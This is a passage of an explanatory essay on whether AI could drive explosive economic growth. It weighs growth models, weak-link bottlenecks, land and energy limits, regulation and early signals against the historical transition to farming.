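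*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that forecasts like these follow trivially from a "knife-edge" assumption. In the simplest models, growth without better technology continues only if k is exactly 1, and eventually levels off if k is even slightly lower. The objection has less force against Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where improving technology can compensate for a k as low as 0.68.

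The feedback also requires machine workers to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even without any improvement in technology, growth would exceed 30% a year if a machine worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. They estimate that enough hardware and electricity to match a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker, in which case saving 20% of output would be enough. But the brain might do ten times as much computing as they assume. The cost would then be $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware prices have been halving about every 2.5 years, which would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. The estimate leaves out robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

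The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of feedback takes, which Ord calls the generation time. For farmers it was a human generation, so population could not grow by more than a few percent a year. AI developers can copy a trained system as soon as they have the computers to run it, but building chip factories and training better systems still takes time. Ord shows that output can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it stays fixed, even rapidly growing improvements only make output grow very steeply.

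Ord also finds a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of a system's capability rather than a power of it, capability eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date. An AI economy could therefore keep accelerating for as long as this process lasted without following the hyperbolic curve that Kremer and Roodman fitted to past growth.

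Better software might shorten the loop most, because it lets the same computers do more research without new factories. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that this feedback could sustain acceleration alone, compared with 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These forecasts are for AI progress, not world product. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would robustly speed up economic growth, while automating research alone might not.

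### Population, speed and displacement

Most of farming's gains went into a larger population, whose members counted as both producers and consumers. Machine workers count only as producers in today's statistics, so for AI to raise world product, each person must consume or invest much more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may be harder than feeding a larger population at the same standard of living. But they see plenty of room for it, since giving everyone the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times without new inventions. Roodman suggests that future accounts might include the welfare of artificial minds. World product could then grow largely through rising numbers of these minds, as it grew with population under farming.

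The two transitions could also differ greatly in speed. Farming spread over some 8,000 years, so even a large level shift added little to world growth in any century. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if machines took over 90% of tasks and could do them in unlimited quantity, output might rise 100-fold. That increase would mean average growth of about 30% a year if it took 17 years, but only 6% if it took 80. The sixfold rise in population that followed farming in parts of Argentina would average under 0.04% a year if spread over 5,000 years. AI could therefore cause explosive growth for a time even if neither AI nor farming ever raised the long-run growth rate.

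The 100-fold figure depends heavily on the supply of machine labour. If AI never added more than nine times the work people already do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that all the computing hardware available at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

The clearest difference is in how the new activity relates to the old. Farming could displace foraging, which is how Hanson explains its CES power of 2.4. Machines that write software, by contrast, enter an economy that also needs people to lay cables, care for patients and negotiate contracts. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. In Hanson's formula this is a power of

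(0.3 − 1) / 0.3 = −2.3

With a negative power, the fast-growing part's growth counts for less as that part gets larger, so the total ends up growing at the rate of the slower part. Hanson's illustration of the next growth mode instead uses industry's power of 0.094, so the new mode gradually takes over. The formulas are not fully comparable, because Hanson combines whole growth modes while Jones and Tonetti combine tasks, and machines can take over more tasks as they improve.

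### Weak links in an automated economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist asks whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted such steady growth.

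Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and infinitely productive software would raise output by at most about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one-half or lower. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at one-third of output, would raise output by just under a fifth.

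These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula instead moves all the labour and equipment from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With the same elasticity and the same third of the economy automated, it gives a gain of 78%. This assumption is also unrealistic, since programmers would not all become equally good nurses or electricians, so the actual gain would probably be in between.

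If machines can never do a few tasks, even very broad automation would raise output without permanently raising its growth rate. If those tasks made up 5% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output 3.6-fold, or about 72-fold if everyone moved to the remaining tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

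They also simulate how growth would change as machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The results in their March 2026 draft depend on how fast machines improve:

- If automation continues as it has across American private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate.
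- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The faster simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates may be too early even if its assumptions about later automation are right.

Both simulations need historical evidence, but neither uses evidence about farming's origins. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half the pace implied by ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate of the gap for private business falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

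Critics mainly dispute how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor cites 13% by 2040 as the fastest growth in the paper, but expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

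Erdil and Besiroglu think the elasticity is probably higher too. They cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States, though substitution between tasks need not be equally easy. They add that automating a steady 1% of tasks each year produces slow growth at first and extremely fast growth later, because weak links constrain everything else until machines take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. Jones considers some acceleration "distinctly possible".

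Weak links also matter less if automation spreads quickly through research. In Davidson and Halperin's simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, yet growth becomes infinite within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, unlimited software adds at most 2% because all other tasks and technologies stay the same. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

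The way tasks fit together may change, and a model calibrated to the past can miss this. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how well AI can substitute for human labour. According to its description, the real pattern of substitution is probably much richer and will change over time. *GATE* also leaves out rules that could keep people in jobs such as judge or lawyer.

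### Land, energy and regulation

Physical limits would eventually end explosive growth, but they need not prevent it from starting. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if land and energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow by a factor of about 70 before land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. The energy limit would allow about 32 years of growth at that rate.

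These limits are much tighter for Hanson's forecast. An economy doubling every two weeks would use up the same land in about 12 weeks and the same energy in 25. To keep growing at that rate for longer, it would have to produce far more from each unit of land and energy. Hanson expected the economy to reach fundamental limits within at most a few decades of the next transition.

People would also have to build factories and power plants fast enough. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth would be only twice as fast as that peak, and that AI would help with the building. There is no comparable precedent for an economy that doubles every few weeks.

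Governments could also slow the spread of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu can point to only two earlier groups of technologies that raised output about tenfold, those of the farming and industrial revolutions. England tried to keep its industrial methods to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. But smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and the government dropped the bans by the 1840s. The large computing centres that AI now needs may be easier to control, but better software and cheaper chips would make control harder over time.

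Erdil and Besiroglu judge each objection unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but several objections together make such growth much less certain. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They base this estimate mainly on growth models and present-day measurements, so it would change little if farming turned out to have caused only a one-time increase rather than faster growth.

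### Early signs of a new growth mode

Hanson expects a new growth mode to be visible before it dominates the economy. It begins as a small sector that already grows at close to the rate the whole economy will later reach. Hanson thinks farming populations grew this way for several millennia before farming became dominant around 5000 BCE. At his doubling times, farming would have taken about 6,000 years to grow from 1% to half of the combined size of farming and foraging. A sector that doubles every year would take seven years to grow from 1% to half of an economy whose other sectors grow at 3.1% a year.

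The table starts when such a sector makes up 1% of world product. The rest of the economy grows at 3.1% a year, the International Monetary Fund's forecast for the whole world in 2026.

| Years from start | Sector's share of world product | Points it adds to growth over the next year | World growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.7 | 6.6% |
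| 3 | 6.9% | 6.9 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 15.2% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 21.7 | 24.1% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 35.0 | 37.0% |

At the start, the sector contributes one percentage point to annual world growth, nearly a third of the growth forecast for 2026, so economists would probably notice it in growth statistics well before it became dominant. Its contribution passes five points after about two and a half years, and world growth passes 30% about three years later.

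Hanson warns that a fast-growing sector can also be a false signal, since most such sectors slow down. The early farming boom in central and northwestern Europe is an example. Anyone who had taken its rate of 0.172% a year as the world's future growth rate would have expected world population to double every 400 years.

Investment would be one of the first limits on a sector that doubled every year. Suppose the sector started at 1% of world output and needed $2.50 of equipment and buildings for each dollar of annual output, and the world invested 20% of its output. Jones and Tonetti use the same capital requirement and investment rate for the American economy. Doubling in the first year would require new investment equal to 2.5% of world output. After a little over three years, it would require 20%, or all of the world's investment. The sector could keep doubling only if its equipment became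 cheaper or more productive, or if people saved much more.

Falling prices could stop the sector even earlier. The table assumes that its share of world product rises with the quantity it produces, but a sector that doubles its output can earn less if buyers do not want twice as much. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, doubling one group of products relative to everything else cuts their share of spending by about 80%. A sector that began at 1% of world product would fall to about 0.2%, and even an unlimited supply of its products would raise total output by only 0.4%. To avoid this, AI would have to take over new tasks fast enough to make up for the falling value of those it already does.

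Growth in computing capacity is therefore a weak sign of a new growth mode unless AI's share of world product rises too. Test performance measures output even less directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This measures what models can do on a set of mostly software tasks. How much that ability adds to world product depends on how many such tasks businesses need done, what the models cost to run, and how much other work still has to wait for people.
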